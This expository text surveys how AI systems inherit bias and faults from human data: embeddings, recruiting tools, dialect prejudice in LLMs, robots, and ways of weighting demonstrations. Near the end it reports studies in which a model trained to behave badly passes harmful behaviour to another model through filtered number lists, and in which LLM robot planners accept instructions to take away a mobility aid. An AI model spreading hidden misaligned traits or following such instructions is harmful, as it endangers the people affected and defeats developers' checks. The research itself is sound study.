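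Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human association they tested. In GloVe word embeddings, flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were (d = 1.50), male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (d = 1.81), and European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (d = 1.41). They also tested the names from a field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview, and those names were also closer to pleasant words in GloVe. This fits the idea that employers and embeddings acquire the same associations, but it does not show that the associations caused the employers' decisions.

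### When an association is a fact and when it is a prejudice

Some of the associations GloVe learned were accurate. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how far the words for 50 occupations leaned towards female terms and the share of women among Americans in those jobs in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with 1990 census figures was 0.84. These correlations are strong, but they do not show that the lean is the right size, because an embedding that doubled every imbalance would produce the same correlations.

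An accurate association can do harm, depending on how people use it. If nine in ten nurses are women, a uniform maker should plan around that figure. But a hospital that marks down a male applicant because of it treats him unfairly, since the share of nurses who are women is not evidence of how well he nurses. An accurate figure can also result from past unfairness. If few engineers are women partly because employers used to turn women away, a program that selects engineers by their resemblance to existing ones will help keep the number low.

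The link between names and pleasantness, by contrast, does not reflect any real difference between groups. People called Jamal are not, as a group, more or less pleasant than people called Greg, so GloVe can only have learned the link from what people tended to write around such names.

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a 2016 draft of the study, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan defined prejudice as bias "identifiable only by its negative consequences". They concluded that no algorithm could remove prejudice unaided, because someone has to know which consequences a society regards as harmful. The published version calls such biased associations "stereotyped" and reserves "prejudiced" for actions based on them. That seems the better wording, since a model may need to know about a stereotype to understand a novel or recognise an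 insult. *AI biases as asymmetries* adds that language models depend on lopsided associations in their data to work at all, so a developer cannot simply remove them all.

### Measured amplification in image labels

Even an accurate association becomes inaccurate if a model exaggerates it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured this in systems that label photographs. One dataset, imSitu, pairs each image with an activity and the person doing it. For each activity, they calculated the share of men:

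b(activity, man) = images with a man ÷ (images with a man + images with a woman).

They then trained a model, had it label new images that had roughly the same mix of people, and calculated the share again from its labels. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training images but only 16% in the model's labels.

Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average imbalance grew by 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. In activities that were already more than 70% male or female, the imbalance grew by 7.2 points on average. "Tuning", which had been 88% male, became entirely male.

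One would expect this from a system that always picks the most likely answer, like the car that rolls through every stop sign because most drivers did. The task was also hard. The model identified both the activity and the participants correctly in only about 24% of images, so it probably fell back on what was typical when a picture was unclear.

Zhao and colleagues then pushed the model's labels towards the ratios in the training data, which cut the amplification by about 40% with almost no loss of accuracy. Because they were aiming for the original imbalance, even a perfect correction would have labelled two thirds of cooks as women, whether or not that was true outside the dataset.

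### Past decisions as labels: Amazon's recruiting tool

Zhao and colleagues' photographs record what people looked like and did. Hiring data can also record what recruiters decided about people, and a tool that learns from those decisions copies the recruiters' judgement. Dastin (2018) described the best-known case for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

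The team had trained the programs on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. They built 500 models for different jobs and places, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

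A shortage of women among the applicants does not by itself explain this. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and recruiters hire a tenth of each group. A program that learns to tell successful résumés from unsuccessful ones has no reason to penalise the word "women's", because it is equally common in both. If the recruiters hire only 5 of the 100 women, the word predicts rejection, and the program learns to penalise it. But a program that only learns what a typical successful résumé looks like would penalise the word even if the recruiters had been fair, because it is rare in the résumés of people the company hired. Dastin's sources did not explain what the models learned to predict, so the fault may lie with Amazon's recruiters, the design of the tool or both.

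Amazon's engineers made the programs neutral to the particular terms they had found, but the programs could still discriminate in other ways, since any word that one sex uses more often can stand in for the neutralised terms. Editing the programs also could not show which rejections in the company's records were mistakes, because a company does not learn how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

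The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Dastin's account relies on five anonymous sources, and Amazon declined to comment on the tool.

### Dialect prejudice

Language models such as GPT-4 can inherit bias from the people who rate their answers as well as from the writers of their training text. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues found that training on these ratings made the models more polite about African Americans but did not remove the underlying prejudice.

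Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched-guise technique, in which linguists play listeners recordings in two dialects and ask what the speakers are like. They gave language models written text in either African American English or Standardized American English. One sentence began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". They asked each model what the person who said this was like, and compared its predictions for the two versions. The prompts never mentioned race. They tested 12 models from five families, the most advanced of which was GPT-4.

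The models associated the dialect with adjectives such as "dirty", "lazy" and "ignorant". Hofmann and colleagues compared the models' adjectives with those Americans chose for African Americans in studies from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012. The models' adjectives matched those from 1933 most closely and those from 2012 hardly better than chance. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive. The adjectives GPT-4 then associated most strongly with African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", whereas for a speaker of the dialect they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

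The prejudice also affected decisions. When asked to match speakers with occupations, the models linked speakers of African American English less strongly with jobs in general. The jobs they associated least with the dialect, such as professor, psychologist and economist, all required a degree, while those they associated most with it included cook, soldier and guard. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used the standard form. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

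Hofmann and colleagues tested the models on Appalachian English and on text with random errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against nonstandard dialects nor a bias against mistakes could explain the results.

Hofmann and colleagues' claim that the models' stereotypes are worse than any recorded in people is less secure. The human studies asked explicitly about African Americans, as the researchers' overt questions to the models did, whereas the hidden test asked about a speaker whose race was not stated. People, like the models, might show more prejudice on the hidden test. In an earlier experiment that they cite, listeners judged a Black speaker to be more criminal and less educated when he gave his alibi in African American English. A fair comparison would give people and models the same sentences.

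In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two model families in the study trained with human feedback, the leading open stereotypes were all positive and the leading hidden ones were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training widened the gap by improving only what the models said openly. Part of the reason may be that raters can mark down an insulting answer but have no reason to object when a model suggests that someone become a cook. The discrimination is visible only when that suggestion is compared with the answer the model would have given if the same person had used another dialect.

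### Models that pass explicit tests

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) found a similar gap without using dialect. The researchers first gave GPT-4 some standard tests of bias, and it did well. When a question could be answered only by relying on a stereotype, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that there was not enough information.

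They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a written version of the Implicit Association Test. A typical prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" and tells the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that are stereotypically female) + (share of Ben's words that are stereotypically male) − 1.

The score is 1 if Julia gets only wedding words and Ben only office words, and it averages 0 if the split is random. In one example, GPT-4 had to assign 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven it gave to "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were in science and mathematics, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

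The models showed stereotyped associations on 19 of 21 topics, most strongly on race. In one example, GPT-4 had to write "white" or "black" after each of 16 words. It wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. But "black" and "white" are also colours, and English speakers link black with mourning and bad luck for reasons that may have little to do with race. The bias was weaker when the prompts used African or Arab names, and the models showed none with Asian or Hispanic names. The racial prejudice is therefore probably smaller than the example suggests.

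It is also unclear how much such a test reveals about behaviour, because the prompt forces a choice and a model may treat it as a request for conventional associations. Psychologists have long argued over what the human version measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one view, that implicit bias reflects regularities in a person's surroundings more than deep-seated individual prejudice. On this view, a model could easily copy the bias, since its surroundings are its training text.

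Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions. They had a model write short profiles of two people and then choose who should do what. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial post and a white candidate for an executive one. The biases in decisions were weaker than those in word associations, and they did not always harm the disadvantaged group, since the models tended to favour gay candidates. The models refused to answer about 20% of the time. Larger models showed stronger stereotypes in the word task but not in the decisions, which is another reason not to use word scores to predict what a model will do.

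Models can often recognise these associations when asked. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT completed a word task of this kind and, when prompted to reconsider, immediately identified the bias in its answer. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) uses this ability to measure bias by having a model give its associations and then reflect on them. According to *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), that paper shows that explicit and implicit bias often diverge, and that methods for removing explicit bias may leave implicit bias in place.

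### Later audits in lending, hiring and medicine

GPT-4 and the Claude 3 models that Bai and colleagues tested are now several generations old. Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to correct a first association. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* finds that this reduces implicit bias in some cases but not others. An audit that makes a model answer at once may therefore overstate the bias it shows when it can reason first, and an audit that allows reasoning may miss bias that appears when a company switches reasoning off to save money.

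Audits of practical decisions have produced differing results. Donald Bowen and colleagues (2024) gave language models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's stated race. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions almost eliminated the gap in approvals.

Other audits have found the opposite bias. Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) asked Claude 2 to make hypothetical decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and found that in some settings it favoured women and non-white people over otherwise identical applicants, but disfavoured older applicants. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) tested several commercial and open models on hiring. In simple tests, a short instruction against discrimination removed the differences. When they added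 realistic details, such as a description of the company and a rule to accept only the best candidates, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%.

The last result shows that a model can pass a simple test for bias and still treat people unequally in a realistic one, and that its bias can differ in direction from the bias in the historical data. A company that assumed its model had copied the old prejudice, and adjusted the scores to compensate, might make the discrimination worse.

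In medicine, models can copy errors that were once taught as fact. *Same child, different risk*, an audit of how language models explain obesity in children, cites work by Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues in which four major commercial models repeated debunked claims about racial differences. Medical schools used to teach some claims of this kind, so a model could have learned them from respectable textbooks. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* looks for bias in clinical decisions by models whose later training suppresses open stereotypes. Hidden bias matters particularly in medicine because a doctor who sees one plausible recommendation cannot tell whether another patient with the same symptoms would have received a different one.

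### Robots

A robot can act on prejudices that its builders never demonstrated to it. In 2022 Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that had learned by imitation to pick up and pack objects. The arm used CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained on images and captions from the internet, to connect words with what its camera saw. The researchers put photographs of people's faces on blocks and gave instructions such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box".

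Nothing in a face shows that someone is a criminal or a doctor, so the robot should have done nothing, but it often picked a block anyway. When told to pick a criminal, it chose Black men more often than white men, and when told to pick a doctor, it chose women less often than men. The demonstrations had taught the robot how to move blocks, but the stereotypes came from CLIP, so selecting the demonstrations carefully would not have prevented this.

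Developers have since begun to use language models to plan what robots do. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested several highly rated models in that role. Some outputs labelled "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" people, as untrustworthy. The models also accepted instructions that a robot should refuse, such as to take away someone's mobility aid. The tests examined the models' written responses, not robots moving among people, so they show what a robot might try to do if its builders added no further checks.

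### Finding out where a bias came from

Suppose an auditor gives a finished model pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name, which sounds white on one and Black on the other. The model invites 45 of 100 applicants with white-sounding names and 50 of 100 with Black-sounding names. To find out where this gap came from, the auditor also needs to run the test on the model as it was before fine-tuning and, if possible, on human recruiters.

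If the recruiters and the early model both invite 50 white-named and 40 Black-named applicants, the early model probably copied a human preference, and later training reversed the gap, shifting it by 15 points. If the finished model still invites 50 and 40, later training did not change the copied bias. If the early model shows no gap and the finished one does, later training introduced it. The auditor can narrow down the source by testing the versions saved after each stage, such as supervised fine-tuning and training on raters' preferences.

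Comparing models with people matters because people do not share every bias that models have. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between comparable items, one described by a person and the other by a language model. On average, the models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than people did. A model that simply copied human preferences would not show that difference. The result does not identify which stage of training produced the difference, so an auditor would again have to compare earlier and later versions of a model to find out.

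Researchers can also look for the source of a bias in the training data. Zhao and colleagues could measure amplification because they knew how many men appeared in the training images. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) traces an embedding's bias back to its training text, so researchers can estimate which documents contributed most. This is much harder for a large language model, whose training text is far bigger and often secret.

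A bias that enters after a model's initial training on text may still come from people. If raters prefer answers that flatter one group, a model trained on their ratings copies that preference from them rather than from the writers of the original text. An auditor can check for this by showing raters pairs of answers that differ only in the group mentioned and comparing the ratings. If the ratings don't differ, the cause may be the written instructions the developer gave the raters, or a side effect of the training.

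An early model is trained only to continue text and may not answer questions sensibly, so the auditor should compare the probabilities it gives to words such as "invite" and "reject", much as Hofmann and colleagues compared predictions for adjectives. The audit should use hidden cues such as dialect as well as explicit labels, because later training may have changed only the model's response to the labels. If a model invites about half of all applicants, reliably detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes roughly 1,600 separate applications per group, so an audit of 100 per group that finds no gap is weak evidence of fairness.

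Outsiders can do most of this with open models whose makers publish both the early and the finished versions. For closed models, usually only the company has the earlier versions and the raters' data. Outside auditors can measure how the finished model treats people, but they have to guess whether it learned that behaviour from the text, the raters or the company's instructions.

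## Selecting and weighting the people to learn from

When a fault comes from the demonstrations, developers can change which demonstrations a model learns from, or how much each one counts. Their methods range from deleting bad clips to estimating how skilled each demonstrator is. All these methods need information that plain behavioural cloning ignores, such as a grader's scores or a record of who gave which demonstration. That information limits how well they can work.

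### Removing bad examples

The simplest way to curate demonstrations is to delete the bad ones, as Tesla's graders did when they passed on only clips of good driving. This works less well when a fault is common. At the stop sign where 90 of 100 drivers roll through and 10 stop, suppose graders delete 80% of the rolling stops and, by mistake, 10% of the full ones. That leaves 18 rolling stops and 9 full stops, so a car that takes the most likely action still rolls through every time. The graders would have to delete more than 90% of the rolling stops to make the car stop.

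Deleting poor demonstrations also discards anything useful in them. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) reports results from a task in which six people steered a robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Two of them were good at it, two were average and two were poor. A cloned policy succeeded in 66% of attempts when it learned only from the good operators, and in 78% when it learned from all six. The full set had three times as many demonstrations, and the benefit of the extra examples apparently outweighed the harm from their lower quality.

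Selecting demonstrations by a crude measure of quality can also remove good examples. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, consider a car that earns points for reaching a goal and loses some for every step it takes. A drive that starts next to the goal scores much higher than one that starts far away, even if both drivers did everything right. Keeping only the high-scoring drives would leave the car with few examples of long approaches, so Cao and Sadigh adjust the score for the starting point.

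They also score whether the learner could perform the movement, since an arm with three joints may be unable to copy a perfect demonstration by an arm with seven. Their software tries to reproduce each demonstration on a simulated copy of the learner and measures how far the result differs from the original.

More recently, robotics researchers have judged demonstrations by their effect on the trained policy. Annie Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on all the demonstrations, let it attempt the task, and trained a classifier to tell its successes from its failures. They used the classifier to filter the demonstrations, which raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points. Christopher Agia and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each demonstration raised or lowered the policy's expected performance. On a standard simulated benchmark, they matched the best existing policies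 with less than a third of the data.

Both methods can find unreliable techniques that people miss when they watch the recordings. But both define quality as success at the task, so a car that rolls through an empty junction without stopping still counts as successful.

### Weighting by confidence

Instead of keeping or deleting each example, a developer can make some count for more than others. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, assume that the demonstrations mix the behaviour of an ideal policy with that of worse ones. A grader looks at a situation and the action taken in it, together called x, and gives a confidence score r(x), which is the probability that x came from the ideal policy. By Bayes' rule,

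p_ideal(x) = r(x) × p(x) ÷ α,

where p(x) is how often x occurs in the data, p_ideal(x) is how often it would occur if the ideal policy had supplied all the data, and α is the average score. The learner therefore gives each example a weight of r(x) ÷ α.

At the stop sign, a grader might give each of the 90 rolling stops 0.05 and each of the 10 full stops 0.9. Dividing each grade by the average, 0.135, gives a rolling stop a weight of 0.37 and a full stop a weight of 6.67. The full stops now carry two thirds of the total weight, so a car that takes the most likely action will come to a full stop. If the grader gives every approach 0.5, each one has a weight of 1 and the grades have no effect.

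Wu and colleagues argue that scores are easier to collect than good demonstrations, because a basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to play well. Their two methods need scores for only some of the examples. One trains a classifier on the scored examples to predict scores for the rest. The other skips this step and mixes the policy's behaviour with the low-scoring behaviour from the data. It trains the policy until the mixture looks like the whole dataset, which happens only when the policy matches the ideal behaviour in the data.

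Both methods were tested on simulated robots. A third of the demonstrations came from an ideal policy and the rest from two half-trained ones. Only 20% of the demonstrations had scores. Both methods did much better than ordinary adversarial imitation, and the method without the classifier came close to the ideal policy in four tasks.

A classifier stood in for the human graders in these tests. The researchers found that both methods still worked well when they added random noise to its scores, and concluded that the methods would tolerate human graders' mistakes. That follows only if those mistakes are also random, and a grader who thinks a slow roll is good driving makes the same mistake every time.

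Often there are no scores. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) compares its method with those of Wu and colleagues, using the reward each demonstrator earned in place of the missing scores. That is fine for an experiment, but a developer who already had a reliable reward function for driving could train the car on it directly.

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) describes a way to learn the weights. An inner loss trains the policy on the weighted demonstrations, while an outer loss measures how good the resulting policy is and adjusts the weights. Someone still has to judge quality, but does so by choosing the outer loss instead of setting the weights.

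### Ranking demonstrations and going beyond the best

Weighting can at most recover the best behaviour in the data. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, wanted a learner that could do better than that. Their method, T-REX, needs a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each situation, and R is the total over a whole trajectory. If trajectory B ranks above trajectory A, the network's probability for that ordering is

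P(B is better than A) = e^R(B) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Training adjusts the rewards to make the given rankings as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize the learned reward.

For example, three drivers might each pass ten stop signs and make two, four and six full stops. A grader ranks them in that order, from worst to best. A reward of one point per full stop would explain the ranking well, since it gives a probability of 0.88 that each driver is better than the next one down. A car trained on this reward would learn that stopping fully at all ten signs earns the most, although no driver did so. A car trained by plain behavioural cloning would learn to stop fully four times in ten, the average of the three drivers.

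Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained game-playing programs. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four of them. In the eighth, Hero, it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games than for winning ones. The researchers also used recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score, and T-REX beat the best player in three of five games.

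The researchers also asked paid online workers to compare videos of the programs' games. Depending on the game, the workers put between 63% and 88% of the pairs in the right order, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrations in five of the eight games. In a separate test with a simulated hopping robot, T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. The errors in that test were random, as in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

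Learned rewards, like cloned policies, can depend on misleading cues. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that, in three benchmark tasks, rewards learned from people's or programs' preferences could predict new preferences accurately and still produce bad policies, even with large amounts of data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates the same kind of confusion with the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so a program can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

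Something similar could happen with the three drivers. If those who stopped more often also drove more slowly between junctions, the network might learn to reward slowness, and the car would crawl along an open road. The extrapolation that lets T-REX outperform its demonstrators can also lead to more extreme mistakes than any of them made.

### Estimating skill without scores

The method that Beliaev and colleagues propose, ILEED, needs neither scores nor rankings, only a record of who gave each demonstration. It assumes that there is one ideal policy and that each person follows it with some random error. The probability that demonstrator i takes action a in situation s is

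π_i(a|s) = ρ × π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ) ÷ (number of possible actions),

where π* is the ideal policy and ρ is the person's skill in that situation. Someone with a skill of 1 follows the ideal policy exactly, and someone with a skill of 0 acts at random. Training searches for the ideal policy and the skill levels that together make the recorded actions most probable. If two drivers usually agree and a third is erratic, the likeliest explanation is that the third is less skilled, so her actions have less influence on the result.

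ILEED lets a demonstrator's skill vary with the situation, so it can learn merging from one driver and parking from another. In one test, each of three simulated demonstrators was perfect at one task and acted at random 90% of the time in the other two. ILEED's policy scored 0.80 out of 1, while the best demonstrator scored 0.58. When all three were perfect at every task, ILEED scored 0.89 and the demonstrators scored 0.94, so its assumptions slightly lowered its score when there was nothing to correct.

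The gains were smaller on real human data. In the square-nut task, ILEED succeeded 66% of the time on average across different mixtures of operators, against 62% for the strongest cloning method. With data from all six operators, the two methods did equally well. ILEED also correctly ranked five groups of online chess players by strength from their endgames, without access to their ratings or the rules of chess.

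### A fault that everyone shares

Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method fits the data better than plain cloning unless all the demonstrators follow the same policy. But the method can fail to remove a bad habit even when the demonstrators differ. In an invented example, three drivers each approach a stop sign 100 times.

| Driver | Rolls through slowly | Stops fully | Drives through at speed | Estimated skill (ρ) |
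|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 96 | 2 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Ben | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Carl | 70 | 15 | 15 | 0.55 |

An ideal policy that always rolls fits these records exactly. For example, Ben's probability of rolling is 0.85 + 0.15 ÷ 3, or 0.90. An ideal policy that rolled 96% of the time would fit equally well, but one that mostly stopped would not. ILEED therefore rates Ana as the most skilled because she rolls most consistently, and it treats full stops as the same kind of slip as driving through at speed. If a fourth driver stopped fully every time, ILEED would give her a skill of 0, the same as a driver who chose at random.

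Rankings fail in the same way if the graders have the same fault as the drivers. If the driver they rank highest rolled through eight out of ten stop signs, T-REX can learn to reward rolling and produce a car that rolls through all ten.

Hiring more graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If five graders each misjudge 20% of clips independently, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time, but if they all misjudge the same clips, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. In that case, one person who checked the car's speed log against the traffic code would help more than extra graders.

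### Learning the bad but asking for the good

Developers can also keep the bad examples and label them. Korbak and colleagues (2023) did this for small language models in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. An automatic scorer rated each piece of the training text, and the researchers put a marker in front of it meaning roughly "good" or "bad". The model learned to predict the kind of text that followed each marker. To generate text, the researchers started with the "good" marker, so the model continued with the kind of text that had followed that marker in training.

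The experiments covered toxic language, text that gave away personal details, and computer code that broke a style guide. Labelling reduced the unwanted output by up to a factor of ten and largely preserved the models' general abilities. It offered a better trade-off between these two goals than filtering out the bad text, and worked better than training on everything first and correcting the model afterwards.

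A driving policy could learn from labelled approaches to a stop sign in the same way. It would learn from all 100 drivers how to brake, watch for pedestrians and pull away, but would associate rolling through the sign with the "bad" label. This method still needs a scorer who recognises rolling through as a fault. The policy also keeps the ability to do it, so anyone who could change the label could bring the habit back.

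### What text filters remove

Mistakes by text scorers affect some groups more than others. Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages that many developers had used to train language models. Its makers had removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues used software to guess each page's dialect and estimated that this filter had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% in white-aligned English. The filter was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay, lesbian or bisexual people, although a fair number of those pages were neither sexual nor offensive.

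Replacing the word list with a trained classifier may not solve the problem. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes an early attempt to make GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, less toxic by training it further on about 150,000 documents from the non-toxic part of a text collection. Albert Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this method and others. The treated models became worse at predicting African American English, and text that mentioned minorities, than at predicting white-aligned English. The classifiers behind these methods tended to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity.

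Such a filter can work against its own purpose. When it removes text written by members of a group, a larger share of the remaining text about them comes from other people. To reduce the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found, a developer would need more text by speakers of the dialect, including ordinary text that contains swear words.

Even text that really is toxic may be useful in training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models with different amounts of toxic text from the web forum 4chan. Models trained on more of it were better at recognising toxicity and represented it internally as more distinct from other things. They produced more toxic text at first, but the researchers could reduce it more easily. When a model represents toxicity separately, engineers can target it specifically, whereas suppressing it in a model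 that has seen little toxic text may also disturb other abilities.

Li and colleagues' result suggests that developers should test how a filter affects a model after all its later training before assuming that cleaner data will make the model better. It does not justify leaving a dataset as it is, because they tested only toxicity and warn that too much toxic text may reverse the benefit.

### Traits in data that seem unrelated

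Checking the content of each example can fail to stop a trait from passing to the learner when another model wrote the examples. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a language model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training.

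They repeated the experiment with a first model they had trained to behave badly, and also removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The second model then gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, such as a request for a wish, while the original model gave none.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two networks start with the same internal numbers, a small training step that makes one imitate the other's outputs also moves its internal numbers towards the other's, whatever the outputs are about. Human demonstrators don't share a starting point with a network, so a racist's shopping lists should not make a model racist in this way. But developers often train models on text from earlier models, and they need to know which model wrote that text and how that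 model behaves.

A model can also pick up behaviour from what people write about machines like it. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with different amounts of discussion about AI. Adding documents about AI systems behaving badly made the models choose bad behaviour more often in test questions, while adding documents about AI systems behaving well cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

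A filter for toxic language would pass most of those documents, since an essay on the dangers of AI can be polite. Deleting such essays would also remove much of what a model could learn about safety. The result for good behaviour suggests that developers could take the less drastic step of adding examples of the conduct they want. However, the models were small by current standards, and the tests measured their answers to questions about scenarios, which may not match what a more capable system would do.

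### Choosing people for their character

Most of the methods described so far evaluate what people did, but Hagendorff (2020), in *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, proposes evaluating the people as well. He objects to collecting as much behavioural data as possible, because the resulting data represent the average of a whole population. He argues that developers should instead select data from the people who are "most competent, eligible, or morally versed" for the task.

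For self-driving cars, he would exclude or give less weight to drivers with traits that predict crashes, such as aggressiveness, impulsiveness and thrill-seeking. Good data would come from experienced drivers who react quickly, follow at a proper distance and rarely shout at other drivers. He adds that these drivers "tend to be female". For language models, he prefers text written by professionals and checked by an editor or reviewer. For online shops, he suggests learning recommendations from customers who care about their health and the environment.

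Hagendorff answers seven objections to his plan, with varying success. He responds to the charge of paternalism by arguing that developers already build values into technology without asking the people it affects, and that choosing those values deliberately is better. That is a fair point, but a deliberate choice can still be a bad one, and his plan gives the affected people little say beyond being able to read a statement of the criteria.

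He largely concedes the privacy objection, which is that a company has to monitor people closely to find out who is impulsive or mentally unwell. His only answer is that companies already do this for advertising and might as well use the data for a good purpose, though he adds that the method could work with anonymous, aggregated data.

Hagendorff argues that misjudging some individuals does little harm, because their data are a small part of a large dataset and only an overwhelming number of mistakes would skew the model. This holds for random mistakes but not for systematic ones. For example, he suggests that search engines give less weight to people who make many typing errors, which would consistently underweight people with dyslexia and many who write in a second language.

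He accepts that his plan discriminates, and defends it by comparing it to a fire service that requires applicants to lift heavy weights. The comparison works for reaction time, which a driver uses directly, but not for sex or income, which only correlate with how people drive. Sex and income are also weak filters. If 92% of men and 85% of women roll through a stop sign, a car that learns only from women and takes the most likely action will still roll through every time. The car's own sensors record whether each driver stopped, so a developer has little reason to guess this from the driver's sex.

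Other writers have suggested learning from people of outstanding character. *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent* (2023) proposes that a group first choose people it judges to be virtuous. Developers would then keep only the actions of these people that comply with fixed rules, and possibly only those that also have good consequences. The filters matter because good people have lapses. For example, a careful driver may still speed when she is late.

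*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) suggests that the records of history's moral exemplars are probably too few to learn from and describe situations unlike today's, while recordings of living people would be "not consistently morally optimal". *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) warns that data from a small number of people can bias what the machine learns about ethics, and recommends using large amounts of ordinary human behaviour instead. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) likewise advises developers to recruit demonstrators from varied backgrounds.

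A broad group dilutes any one person's quirks but keeps the habits that most people share. A small, select group may lack some of those habits, but its own quirks have more influence. For driving, a developer could avoid part of this dilemma by recording many kinds of people and selecting individual actions that meet a legal standard, such as the definition of a full stop. Moral conduct in general has no such agreed test, and the choice of who judges the actions may matter more than the choice of who demonstrates them.

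### When to keep the faults

Whether a demonstration is bad also depends on what the developer wants to build. Engineers test self-driving cars in simulators because they could never drive enough real miles to prove that a car is safe. The other vehicles in the simulator should behave like real ones. If every simulated driver stops at stop signs, a car that relies on others to stop will pass the test but may crash into a real driver who doesn't stop.

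Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, built driver models from recordings of traffic on a California highway. They replaced 100 of the recorded vehicles with simulated ones and trained these by adversarial imitation. Earlier models of this type had collided, left the road and braked hard too often, so the researchers added penalties for all three. The new models collided and left the road less often, and their lane changes and spacing were closer to those of the human drivers.

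Penalties make a simulation more realistic when they remove errors introduced by the learning, but less realistic when they remove something people really do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show mathematically that a strict ban on some behaviour stops the model from reproducing it even if it occurs in the recordings. They expect this to matter little, since recorded drivers normally stay on the road. But people do sometimes brake hard, and a self-driving car needs to practise handling those moments. A safer approach would be to set the penalty so that simulated drivers brake hard about as often as recorded ones.

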